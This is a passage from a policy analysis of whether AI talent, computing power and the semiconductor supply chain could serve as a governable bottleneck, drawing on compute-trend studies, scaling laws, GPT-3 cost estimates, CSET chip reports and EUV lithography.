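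The idea still has supporters. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) builds on Belfield to argue that AI workers can steer development away from geopolitical harm. But Washenko (2026) reports in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* that a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government for regulation. Asking the state to act is a different strategy from withholding labour, and it does not depend on the signatories being hard to replace.

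### A bottleneck that governments cannot easily hold

Talent does well on the first of the eight tests for an AI counterpart to fissile material, because until recently nobody could build an advanced system without skilled people, who took years to train. It does worse on the tests that concern control. People can resign, emigrate and teach. A researcher who trains five doctoral students adds five researchers without losing any expertise, whereas giving away uranium reduces a country's supply.

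Separating harmful skills from harmless ones is even harder. Dafoe recalled that American planners in 1946 had looked for the intrinsically dangerous steps in nuclear development, so that an international body could control the sites where they took place. No part of an AI education is comparable, because the same training prepares someone to detect tumours or to guide missiles.

A democratic government also has to respect people's rights, so it cannot lawfully confine scientists for what they know, even though it can seize an unlicensed shipment of centrifuge parts. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them. Measures that make researchers feel profiled can drive away people the rules would not have excluded.

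Talent can still be important to progress. For *The Main Resource Is the Human* (2023), CSET asked more than 400 AI researchers what held their work back. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* gives the survey dates as June and July 2022, a few months before the American chip controls. A later conference paper by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues on the same survey reports more than 500 participants and describes them as researchers in the United States.

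More respondents named talent than compute as important to their projects' success, as a priority for extra money, and as a limit on which projects they could pursue. They rejected projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute. Academics and people in industry gave broadly similar answers, although academics spent less on compute and more often said their need for it was growing faster than their access to it.

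CSET concluded that compute is not an all-purpose lever for promoting AI progress. That is fair for the field as a whole, since most researchers do not train the largest models. But the minority who used the most compute worried more than other respondents about lacking it, and more often wanted to spend extra money on it. A government concerned about the most capable systems would care mainly about this minority, whose answers are hard to see in an average over several hundred researchers.

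The survey also measured what limits research, not what a government can withhold. A hospital may be short of surgeons, yet an outsider who wanted to obstruct it would find its scalpels easier to intercept. CSET's respondents gave good reasons to train and attract more people, but their answers do not show how one country could keep such people from another.

### Talent after 2022

Pay for top researchers has since risen far above the salaries Belfield cited. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher a package worth about $250 million over four years. Companies evidently still regard a few individuals as very hard to replace. But Google's staff had less success opposing military contracts than they did in 2018, so high pay for a few people does not guarantee that employees as a group can dictate policy.

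China has also begun to guard its AI researchers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. Other reports said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. An authoritarian government can restrict departures more easily than a democracy can, but this only keeps the people it already has, and it may discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning.

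DeepSeek also weakens the case for denying China talent through visas. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced about 200 researchers named on the company's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had ever had an American affiliation, so stricter American visa rules could not have denied most of them their training.

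Migration between the United States and Europe has also shifted. According to interface, more AI talent is now moving to Europe than in the other direction, for the first time in years. The American advantage that MacroPolo measured in 2019 depended on where people chose to work, and those choices can change within a few years.

AI systems now do some of the work that companies once needed scarce engineers for, including much of the programming. This weakens the assumption that only people can supply research skill, although the systems do not yet replace the judgement of the best researchers. A laboratory short of engineers can partly make up for the shortage by running more copies of a model, if it has enough chips.

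## What first made computing power look different?

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every conventional program in a well-known image recognition contest. Its designers had trained it for five or six days on two graphics cards that any video game player could buy. This did not suggest that AI depended on a scarce physical input, and the early view that it would run on ordinary hardware still seemed reasonable. By 2020 OpenAI needed what was effectively one of the world's five largest supercomputers to train its language model GPT-3. Between 2018 and 2020 researchers began to measure this change and ask what it meant. Most were interested in forecasting, fairness or national competition, and few were thinking about control.

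### Counting the compute in a training run

The figure that later writers often cite comes from *AI and compute*, a May 2018 OpenAI blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They estimated the compute used to train individual models, rather than the speed of single chips or the size of data centres, because they thought the total for one model was most likely to track how powerful the best systems were. Their unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

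For most models they counted the operations directly. Where a paper gave too little detail, they multiplied the number of chips by peak speed, training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33 per cent, since chips never reach their theoretical speed in practice. AlexNet allows both methods:

- **By operations:** 1.2 million images × 90 passes through the images × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps × 2 operations per step × 3
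- **By hardware:** 2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33

The final 3 in the first line covers one forward pass through the network and one backward pass, which adjusts the weights and takes about twice as much computation. Both methods give a little under 0.006 petaflop/s-days. Amodei and Hernandez aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

OpenAI's chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, ends with a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Training it took 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, whereas doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced only a sevenfold rise. Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. When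 OpenAI later extended the data back to 1959, it found that the compute used by older systems had roughly followed Moore's law until 2012.

The exact rate depends on which models one counts. A recount published in 2021 put the doubling time between 2012 and mid-2021 at 6.2 months. Over five years that gives an 800-fold rise, compared with 200,000-fold for a doubling time of 3.4 months. The slower rate is still far above Moore's law, so the largest runs were becoming more expensive even as chips got cheaper, contrary to what the early writers had expected.

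Amodei and Hernandez also wrote that compute is "unusually quantifiable", whereas algorithmic innovation and data are hard to track. This matters more for the search than the growth rate, because none of the other candidates had offered a unit comparable to the significant quantity. But they wanted the number for forecasting, and they advised policymakers to consider more funding for academic research. They thought the hardware used in the largest training runs of the day cost less than $10 million to buy, which a government or a large company could easily have afforded.

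They had also selected famous results that used a lot of compute for their time, so the trend describes the most compute-intensive work and reveals little about the rest of the field. They did list important results that had needed very little. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3. Its training run took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of the figure for AlphaGo Zero. A laboratory without much hardware could still have the idea, even if it lacked the hardware to take it very far.

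Others soon questioned what the post's trend meant. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, examined what would follow if experiments kept growing so fast. According to *On AI and Compute*, a later forum essay, he thought the pace was unsustainable but expected researchers to pass some interesting milestones first. Ben Garfinkel was more pessimistic in AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*. He reasoned that if recent progress had taken a 300,000-fold increase in compute, each further increase might produce less progress than people assumed. This is a fair objection to optimistic forecasts, but it also strengthens the case for compute as a control point, because progress that takes enormous amounts of compute is easier to restrict through compute than progress that takes a little.

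### Where training takes place

Two months before the OpenAI post, Tim Hwang of the MIT Media Lab connected hardware with control in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018). He complained that most accounts of AI mentioned computers only to say that they had become faster. He wanted to know where the chips were, who made them and what they were good at. Neural networks dated from the 1950s, and he argued that they would have stayed weak without modern processors even if the data had been available earlier. Graphics chips suited neural networks because training consists of many identical calculations, which such a chip can spread across its many small cores.

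Hwang expected training to stay in a fairly small number of data centres because it needed so much computation and energy. He expected inference to spread as companies built specialised low-power chips for phones, cameras and cars. The spread of inference would make misuse harder to stop, since someone who runs a model on their own device does not depend on a cloud company that might notice. It would also make a flawed model harder to repair after sale. He concluded that regulators might put more responsibility on developers before they release a model.

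In his conclusion, he described hardware as "more centralized, more able to be monitored" than software and data, and therefore as a possible point of control. This was partly because a few companies designed and made most of the relevant chips. He also noted that the United States already required a government review before companies could export computers above certain performance thresholds to some countries. The later rule on geospatial software did not set a performance threshold.

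Compute was also starting to replace data in some kinds of training. A robot can practise in a simulated warehouse, and a Go program can generate its own games, so a company with enough chips may not need a large collection of real examples. Hwang expected this to favour firms such as Google and Facebook, which already owned a lot of hardware. Replacing data with compute also makes data less useful as a control point, as synthetic data later did.

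He was not certain the opportunity would last. Researchers were working on methods that learn from a few examples or carry knowledge from one task to another, and either might reduce the need for compute. Developers might also spread training across many separate devices. He saw that dependence on hardware, and worry about access to it, could encourage people to find ways around it, whereas nobody has found a comparable way around fissile material.

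### One input among several

Hwang's paper quickly reached the new field of AI governance. Allan Dafoe cited it and the OpenAI post in *AI Governance*, his August 2018 research agenda for the Future of Humanity Institute. The agenda lists compute, talent, data and time as inputs to AI progress, and a later passage adds insight and money. Dafoe asked how to measure each input, who had how much of it, and which was likely to become a bottleneck, but he did not pick one.

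A footnote illustrates what a bottleneck would mean. Suppose that progress depends on three inputs like this:

progress = min(X, Y, Z)

The scarcest input then sets the pace, and adding more of the other two achieves nothing. If AI worked this way, a government that controlled any one necessary input could limit AI development as a whole. But Hwang's examples of simulation and self-play show that some inputs can partly replace others, so a shortage of one only raises the cost. The value of controlling an input depends on how well others can replace it, and in 2018 nobody had good enough measurements to know.

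Dafoe mentioned compute once more when he turned to security. He asked what models existed for "completely or partially closing AI research or assets (like compute)", what legal tools a state might use, and what the drawbacks would be. Compute was only an example in his question, though the mention looks significant in hindsight.

The passage on avoiding an AI race covers verification and control. Dafoe suggested six conditions that make international cooperation more likely:

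1. The parties see a strong common interest.
2. They otherwise trust each other.
3. They agree on what compliance means.
4. Compliance is easy to verify, quickly and in public.
5. Being cheated would not be disastrous, for example because a cheater needs a long time to gain an advantage.
6. The temptation to cheat is low in other respects.

He thought AI did worse than other technologies on the last four, though creative technical work might improve the fourth and fifth. Much of the success of nuclear safeguards on those two comes from fissile material.

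Dafoe then set out four kinds of international body. The weakest would write safety standards. The next, modelled on the IAEA or the World Trade Organization, would also check compliance and authorise sanctions. A stronger body could enforce the rules itself. He called the last the "Atomic Development Authority" model, after the American proposal of 1946, in which an international agency would control the dangerous materials directly. When he applied this model to AI, however, he described an agency with a monopoly on developing the technology, and the agenda identified no equivalent of uranium for it to control.

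### Power laws for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI supplied some of the missing measurements in January 2020 with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many transformers to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a text. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The researchers measured performance by the loss, a number that falls as a model assigns higher probability to the text that actually follows.

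The loss followed three power laws, each of which holds when the other factors are not the limit:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. The trend in compute held across eight orders of magnitude, provided the developer divided the compute well between a larger model and more training.

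Improvement is reliable, but the small exponents mean that it takes large increases in compute. Ten times the compute reduces the loss to 10^−0.05, or 89 per cent, of its earlier value. Halving the loss would take 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Nobody can tell from the loss alone what a model will be able to do, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curves must flatten eventually. The constants also depend on the text and on how the researchers split it into tokens.

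Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of a transformer mattered very little. They could vary the ratio of its width to its depth 40-fold with only a slight effect on the loss, as long as the total number of parameters stayed the same. This was evidence against one of the early writers' hopes, that a clever design might make large machines unnecessary. The evidence was limited because tests on transformers cannot rule out a better kind of network, and the transformer had replaced older designs only a few years before.

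The laws also gave developers a reason to spend more. A company could train a few small models, fit a curve to their results and estimate how well a much larger one would perform before paying to train it. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger models, so that ten times the compute would go towards about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits this conclusion with leading to models such as GPT-3.

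DeepMind later showed that this advice had undervalued data. Its Chinchilla model was a quarter the size of its earlier model Gopher but outperformed it after training on about four times as much text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists almost the same training compute for the two, at 5.6 × 10^23 and 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The finding changed how developers should divide compute between model size and data, but training a model of that kind still took just as much.

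### How many chips did GPT-3 need?

OpenAI tested the prediction in May 2020 with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used a similar training method and called the enlargement relatively straightforward. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. It answered 64 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly without examples and 71 per cent with them, which matched or beat the best specially trained systems under the same conditions. It still did poorly on some tests of logical inference between sentences.

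The compute follows from a rule that Kaplan and colleagues had used. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token on the way forward, and the backward calculation costs twice as much, which makes six operations in all:

6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens = 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

This is 3,640 petaflop/s-days. It is also roughly three times the figure for a human brain's first 30 years at Moravec's estimate.

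Converting the total into chips and days requires a realistic speed. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip released in 2020, has an advertised peak of 312 × 10^12 operations a second for the low-precision arithmetic common in training. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) cites an experiment that achieved 163 × 10^12 on a large language model, or 52 per cent of the peak. At that speed, one chip would need 1.93 × 10^9 seconds, or about 22,300 days.

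| Hardware | Time to train GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| A standard laptop | About 3,600 years |
| 1 A100 | 61 years |
| 8 A100s, one typical server | 7.6 years |
| 100 A100s | 223 days |
| 1,000 A100s | 22 days |

The laptop figure uses Lohn and Musser's estimate that a laptop takes about a year to complete one petaflop/s-day. OpenAI actually used the older V100, which has a peak of 125 × 10^12 operations per second. At the 33 per cent utilisation that Amodei and Hernandez assumed, 1,000 V100s would take 88 days.

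Many ordinary computers would not have been a practical substitute, because they would have had to keep exchanging results over slow connections. Suppose a worm like Slammer gave someone control of 75,000 modern laptops. In principle, the laptops could perform GPT-3's calculations in 18 days. But at two bytes per parameter, a full update to the model is 350 gigabytes, which would take almost eight hours to send at 100 megabits a second. GPT-3's training took about 94,000 steps, so with one exchange per step, the laptops would spend some 80 years on communication. Cleverer methods can reduce the traffic, but in 2020 a developer who wanted a model of this size still needed specialised chips in one place with very fast connections between them.

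This was a large change from GPT-2, which students had rebuilt within months. OpenAI published the method for GPT-3 too, but even a student who fully understood it still needed the cluster. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, says one participant compared the work to particle accelerator experiments. The comparison applied to the people as much as the machines, since different teams had to run the experiments, maintain the computers and look for dangerous behaviour.

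A developer could no longer do a training run of this size unnoticed on ordinary computers, but could still do one unnoticed in an ordinary building. A thousand A100s draw about 400 kilowatts before cooling, too little to stand out in an industrial district, and they emit nothing as distinctive as the traces that nuclear inspectors look for. An outsider would have had a better chance of noticing the purchase or rental of the chips. A determined buyer could also afford the run. Lohn and Musser estimated that training GPT-3 likely cost about $4.6 million at cloud rental prices.

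### The triad and the divide

In August 2020, Ben Buchanan's CSET paper *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* grouped these inputs as data, algorithms and computing power. He summarized the idea this way: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computer scientists had long used the same division, as Buchanan acknowledged. His contribution was to present it to security policymakers, who tended to discuss AI as a single thing.

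Unlike Dafoe's list, the triad leaves out talent, or at least treats it only as the source of algorithms. It therefore describes what a system consists of, but gives a less complete account of what a country needs to build one. It also gives compute equal standing with the other two inputs, which had received more attention. Of the three, only compute depends on physical goods, which a government could count or withhold.

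Two months later, in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed examined who had access to those goods and coined the term "compute divide" for the gap between large firms and less prestigious universities. According to *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), they analysed 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, found that the gap was widening, and named access to computing power as the cause.

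Publication records show who takes part in research but are weaker evidence of why. Large firms were also hiring professors away from universities and had data that academics could not obtain, which could account for part of the pattern. Still, the explanation fits what OpenAI had reported about costs and the academics' answers in CSET's later survey.

Ahmed and Wahed saw the divide as an injustice. If only a few rich organisations can do the most demanding research, those organisations decide what AI is for, and everyone else has less chance to find its faults. A regulator might instead see fewer organisations to supervise. These views favour conflicting policies, because public funds that give more universities large clusters also add to the number of places where someone could train a powerful model.

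Within a few years, the emphasis on hardware had become common in Washington. CSET's *How Important is Compute to the Future of AI* calls the belief that compute will be the key bottleneck, and therefore a convenient lever, the "predominant narrative." The paper presents survey evidence against that belief, which CSET had also challenged in an earlier publication.

### Could anyone afford the trend?

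Lohn and Musser argued in January 2022 that the growth could not continue for long. At Google's advertised prices, one petaflop/s-day cost about $450. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, one run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion American fusion laboratory, by October 2022. The cost would pass that of the search for the Higgs boson, about $13 billion, in May 2023, and US annual GDP in June 2026.

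Even if chips became cheaper, so that the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. The supply of chips set another limit. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million suitable processors reached data centres each year. If the trend continued, one model would need all of them for three years by the end of 2025. Their estimate was generous, but a tenfold error would have shifted the date by only about a year.

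The third obstacle was coordinating many chips, because the largest models no longer fitted on one. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model that Nvidia helped to build, occupied 280 graphics chips, which constantly passed results to one another. Adding chips increased this traffic, and some experts doubted that developers could divide the work much further.

Lohn and Musser suspected the slowdown had already begun. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, when the trend would have implied 20,000. They expected future progress to depend more on better algorithms and on models for specific uses, and they advised governments to invest in talent instead of trying to outspend rivals on compute. If they were right, compute would become less important soon after it had started to look like a control point.

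Those who doubted that the 3.4-month doubling would last were right. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022. This was eight times the figure for GPT-3, released 23 months earlier, whereas the old trend implied a rise of more than a hundredfold. The trend also implied that a training run would cost as much as the American economy produces in a year by June 2026, and none came close. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also finds that compute for the largest models grew more slowly from the start of the 2020s, and suggests that demand for such models was weakening.

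Even the slower growth was very fast. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (March 2024), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the increase in computing power for leading systems at 350 million-fold over 13 years. That is a doubling about every five and a half months. Developers did work on algorithms and specific uses, as Lohn and Musser had predicted, but they also bought more chips than ever.

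Computing power could also serve as a control point even if the amount used for training stopped growing. Had growth stopped in 2020, a developer would still have needed hundreds of specialised chips to train another GPT-3 in a month. Further growth mainly reduces the number of organisations that can compete at the frontier. CNAS (2024) projected that private companies could pay for far larger runs without government help, and that rising costs might leave only a few companies at the frontier even as older capabilities became cheaper and spread.

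## Where does the chip supply chain narrow?

The need for hundreds of specialised chips does not limit AI development if anyone can make them. Between 2019 and 2021, CSET researchers, including Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, traced the supply chain for AI chips back to the machines and chemicals used to make them. They looked for chokepoints, steps that a few suppliers in the United States and allied countries controlled and that China could not easily replace.

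### How well older chips can substitute

A shortage of advanced chips matters only if older or general-purpose chips are poor substitutes. *AI Chips* (Khan and Mann, 2020) found that AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than general-purpose processors at AI work, partly because they calculate at low precision. Old AI chips are a poor substitute for new ones mainly because of electricity costs, since their larger transistors switch more slowly and use more energy.

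Manufacturers name each generation of chipmaking, or node, by a length in nanometres (nm), such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The label no longer matches the size of any part of the chip, but each new node fits roughly twice as many transistors into the same area. To compare nodes, CSET modelled the cost of making a chip and running it for three years. The model starts from the specifications of Nvidia's P100 graphics chip and keeps the number of transistors constant, so an older node needs a larger chip or several of them. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, used the results to estimate what a country would lose if others cut it off from the newer nodes:

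| Nodes cut off | Cost of the best remaining chips, relative to 5 nm |
|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times |
| 16 nm and below | 5 times |
| 5 nm and below | Under 2 times |

Khan and Mann concluded that nobody could realistically stay at the frontier without state-of-the-art chips. That is probably true of a company whose competitors have them, but a government might accept the higher cost of using older chips. Khan and Mann cite a cost of $100 million for training a leading system, yet GPT-3, released a month after their report, cost about $4.6 million on Lohn and Musser's estimate. Even if older chips made that training run five times as expensive, it would cost $23 million. A bomb maker, by contrast, cannot replace uranium-235 with any quantity of uranium-238. Relying on older chips does become harder as training runs grow, because it also requires more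 electricity, more buildings and more chips for engineers to keep working together.

### From design to finished chip

Khan, Mann and Peterson's *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) gave the most detailed breakdown of who does what in chipmaking. Making one chip can take more than 1,000 steps and 70 border crossings. The paper combined company accounts with industry data, mostly for 2019, and assigned each firm to the country of its headquarters, so an Intel factory in Ireland counts as American.

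| Step | Share of the industry's value | Largest market shares | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 29.8% | US 47%, South Korea 19% | 5% |
| Design software | 1.5% | US 96% | Under 1% |
| Reusable design blocks | 0.9% | US 52%, Europe 43% | 2% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | US 33%, South Korea 22%, Taiwan 19% | 7% |
| Fabrication equipment | 14.9% | US 44%, Japan 29%, Europe 23% | 1% |
| Wafers | 2.5% | Japan 56%, Taiwan 16%, Europe 14% | 4% |
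| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | Taiwan 29%, US 28% | 14% |
| Tools for assembly, testing and packaging | 2.4% | Japan 44%, US 23% | 9% |

The value column is based partly on companies such as Nvidia, which design chips and pay others to make them. These payments came to $59.5 billion on sales of $106.6 billion, or 56 per cent. Companies such as Intel and Samsung both design and make their chips and publish no such split, so Khan and colleagues assumed the same 56 per cent for them. That is a bold assumption, since a memory maker may well spend its money differently. Khan and colleagues then counted what remained after fabrication and packaging as the value of design.

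The size of an input's market is also a poor guide to how much leverage it gives. Fabs use light-sensitive chemicals called photoresists to print circuits, and no fab can work without them. Yet the world spent only $3.3 billion on photoresists in 2019, less than 1 per cent of chip sales.

Engineers first decide what the chip must do, then draw its circuits and turn them into a physical layout. Nvidia had 73 per cent of the market for the powerful standalone graphics chips used in AI training, and AMD, also American, had the rest. China's only significant designer of such chips sold $36 million worth in 2019, at the outdated 28 nm node. Chinese firms did better with chips designed only for AI. Huawei's Ascend 910 was competitive with the leaders, but it used foreign design blocks and a Taiwanese company manufactured it. Nvidia still leads, and by late 2025 it accounted for about half of the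 AI chips that the five largest designers had sold and over 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Google came second, mostly with chips for its own data centres.

No one can lay out billions of transistors by hand, so designers rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software. Four companies had 90 per cent of the market: Synopsys with 37, Cadence with 25, Mentor Graphics with 15 and Ansys with 13. Synopsys has since bought Ansys, which leaves three. The leading chipmakers give these firms early access to the details of each new manufacturing process, so newcomers start later. Chinese EDA companies had about 300 engineers, compared with more than 5,000 at Synopsys alone. Designers also license ready-made design blocks, especially from the British firm Arm, whose designs went into 95 per cent of Chinese chips.

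Fabrication starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Machines deposit a film of material on it and coat the film with photoresist. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a photomask, and the light makes parts of the photoresist dissolve. Other machines etch the exposed pattern into the film, clean the wafer and polish it flat. The fab repeats this for dozens of layers, with inspections throughout.

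Few companies can do this at the newest nodes. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted the chipmakers that had, or planned to have, the capacity to produce at each node or below it:

| Node | 180 nm | 90 nm | 45 nm | 22 nm | 16 nm | 10 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of first mass production | 1999 | 2003 | 2007 | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 | 2020 |
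| Chipmakers | 94 | 48 | 26 | 16 | 12 | 5 | 3 |

Branwen had found the same pattern in 2012, with lower figures. The cost of a state-of-the-art fab had since risen to more than $10 billion, which only a company with enormous sales could recover. Of the last three companies at the leading edge, Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung were making 5 nm chips, and Intel was still trying to. Today nearly all leading-edge AI chips come from TSMC, whoever designs them.

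Such counts can overstate the capacity of firms that are still expanding. Khan and Flynn estimated that SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, had 2.6 per cent of world capacity at 16 nm and below, but warned that much of this was aspirational. Nine months later, Khan and colleagues put the actual figure at 0.2 per cent.

For materials, the supply chain narrows after mining. China produced 64 per cent of the world's raw silicon and 96 per cent of its low-grade gallium, but five companies from Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea led in wafers, and Japanese firms sold 90 per cent of photoresists. China's best photoresists were suited to 150 nm chips.

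The last step is to cut up the wafer, test the chips and seal each one in a package. This takes more labour and less expertise than the other steps, and China had the world's second-largest contract industry for this work. CSET saw little leverage for the United States here. It expected memory chips to stop being a serious obstacle for China because they are easier to make than processors.

AI has since made both judgements seem less reliable. The most expensive part of an AI chip is now its high-bandwidth memory, which TSMC packages with the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American firm Micron make most of this memory. Epoch AI considers it perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025. A list of chokepoints can therefore go out of date within five years, even if the industry remains concentrated.

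### Why one Dutch company makes the EUV machine

Five companies had about 65 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment in 2019: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from the United States, Tokyo Electron from Japan and ASML from the Netherlands. Most types of machine have at least two or three makers, but only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

The smallest detail that a lithography machine can print is roughly:

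R = k × λ / NA

λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the manufacturing process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best machines before EUV use light of 193 nm and have an NA of 1.35. With k at 0.3, they print details of about 43 nm. An EUV machine uses light of 13.5 nm with an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12 nm. Fabs can get finer patterns out of the older machines by printing one layer in several offset passes, as TSMC did for its first 7 nm chips, but every pass adds cost and chances for error. Khan and colleagues considered EUV necessary for mass production at 5 nm.

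EUV light is hard to produce and handle. Inside the machine, a laser strikes tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into a plasma that emits the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors. One machine contains about 100,000 parts. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, another German company, Trumpf, makes the lasers, and an American subsidiary of ASML makes the light source.

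ASML's monopoly came from decades of spending on a technology that might never have worked. In the late 1990s a consortium of American chipmakers paid US national laboratories to develop it, and ASML joined the consortium. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, never brought an EUV machine to market. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23 per cent of ASML and help pay for the research, since they all needed the result. A second supplier would have to repeat all this for few customers. Flynn gives a price of $116 million a machine, and Khan and colleagues put total sales for 2019 at $3.1 billion, which implies about 27 machines worldwide.

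Khan considered a chokepoint more robust if the item is tangible and hard to steal or copy, if it is expensive, if making it takes know-how that is hard to write down, and if economies of scale keep the number of suppliers small. EUV machines meet all these conditions, but design software does not, despite the 96 per cent American share, because people can copy it.

The Dutch government decided in 2019 not to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China. CSET estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop a commercial EUV machine, and might never succeed. In November 2026 Epoch AI still listed ASML as the only company making them.

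### Flynn's argument by elimination

CSET (2019) had sent the Commerce Department a comment on AI export controls in January 2019. Flynn's brief of February 2020 opens in much the same way and sets out the full argument:

1. A government could try to control exports of AI software, algorithms, data sets, chips or the equipment that makes chips.
2. General-purpose software, untrained algorithms and most data sets will spread anyway, and controls on them would hurt American developers.
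3. Existing rules already cover software for sensitive applications, trained algorithms and military data.
4. Broad controls on chips alone would encourage China to make its own.
5. A few firms in democratic countries make the equipment, which China would struggle to copy, smuggle or steal.
6. Governments should therefore control the equipment first and restrict chips only for particular uses and users.

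The strength of this kind of argument depends on which options it considers. Flynn mentions talent only to warn that export controls might drive foreign researchers away, and leaves out design software, materials and cloud computing, all of which Khan later added. Design software and materials fit Flynn's conclusion because they are also inputs to chipmaking. Cloud computing fits less well, because customers abroad can rent chips without anyone exporting them.

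The objections to controlling general software and published algorithms were already strong, but it is less clear that existing rules covered the rest. A month before the brief appeared, the Commerce Department had introduced the satellite-imagery software rule that Bown examined, so officials evidently saw a gap.

Flynn's evidence about chips is the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. In early 2015, which the brief misdates to 2016, the American government stopped Intel from selling Xeon processors to Chinese supercomputing centres. China used its own processors instead, and in June 2016 TaihuLight became the fastest computer in the world. But a new processor takes years to design, and an earlier Chinese supercomputer had run on Sunway processors in 2011, so China's designers were well under way before the ban. The case proves that a ban on chips can fail, but it is weak evidence that the ban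 caused the substitution. Flynn adds that China may have made the processors with imported equipment, which is a better argument for controlling the equipment.

The brief gives American firms 47 per cent of the equipment market, Japanese firms 30 and Dutch firms 17, close to the later CSET figures. It notes that existing controls had not led China to replace the foreign machines with its own, which it attributes to the difficulty and expense of building them. But it also says that governments usually granted licences for equipment a generation or two behind the newest. A Chinese fab that could buy good foreign machines had little reason to pay to develop worse Chinese ones. The record before 2020 therefore provides little evidence of how China would respond to a real ban.

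The claim about smuggling has proved more accurate. Lithography machines fill a room and are easy to damage, and the supplier's engineers usually help install them. Khan knew of no case of chipmaking equipment being diverted within China. Chips are much easier to move, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025.

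Flynn's conclusion holds up under these checks, but it depends on the cooperation of allies. If the United States alone had stopped selling to China, Japanese and Dutch firms could have kept supplying much of what China needed, including all of its advanced lithography. The simplest option Khan identified was to control only lithography, but that required the Dutch government to agree. If it refused, the United States and Japan could withhold other machines, such as those for advanced etching and inspection. Khan thought a ban on everything at once would be the most secure, because China might catch up in one kind of machine but would find it daunting to replace them all at the same time.

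### Theories of dependence

*Weaponized Interdependence*, by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019), helps to explain why concentrated supply gives a state power. It argues that global economic networks tend to form around a few hubs, because everyone gains from connecting where others already have. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off (the chokepoint effect). The paper's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messages banks use to arrange international payments. The United States used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist funds after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

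The theory also requires that the state have laws and agencies able to use the hub. The Dutch government had authority over ASML, but the Netherlands, a small trading country, was less willing than the United States to confront China. The panopticon effect received less attention in the chip debate, although ASML sold 27 machines a year and knew where each one was.

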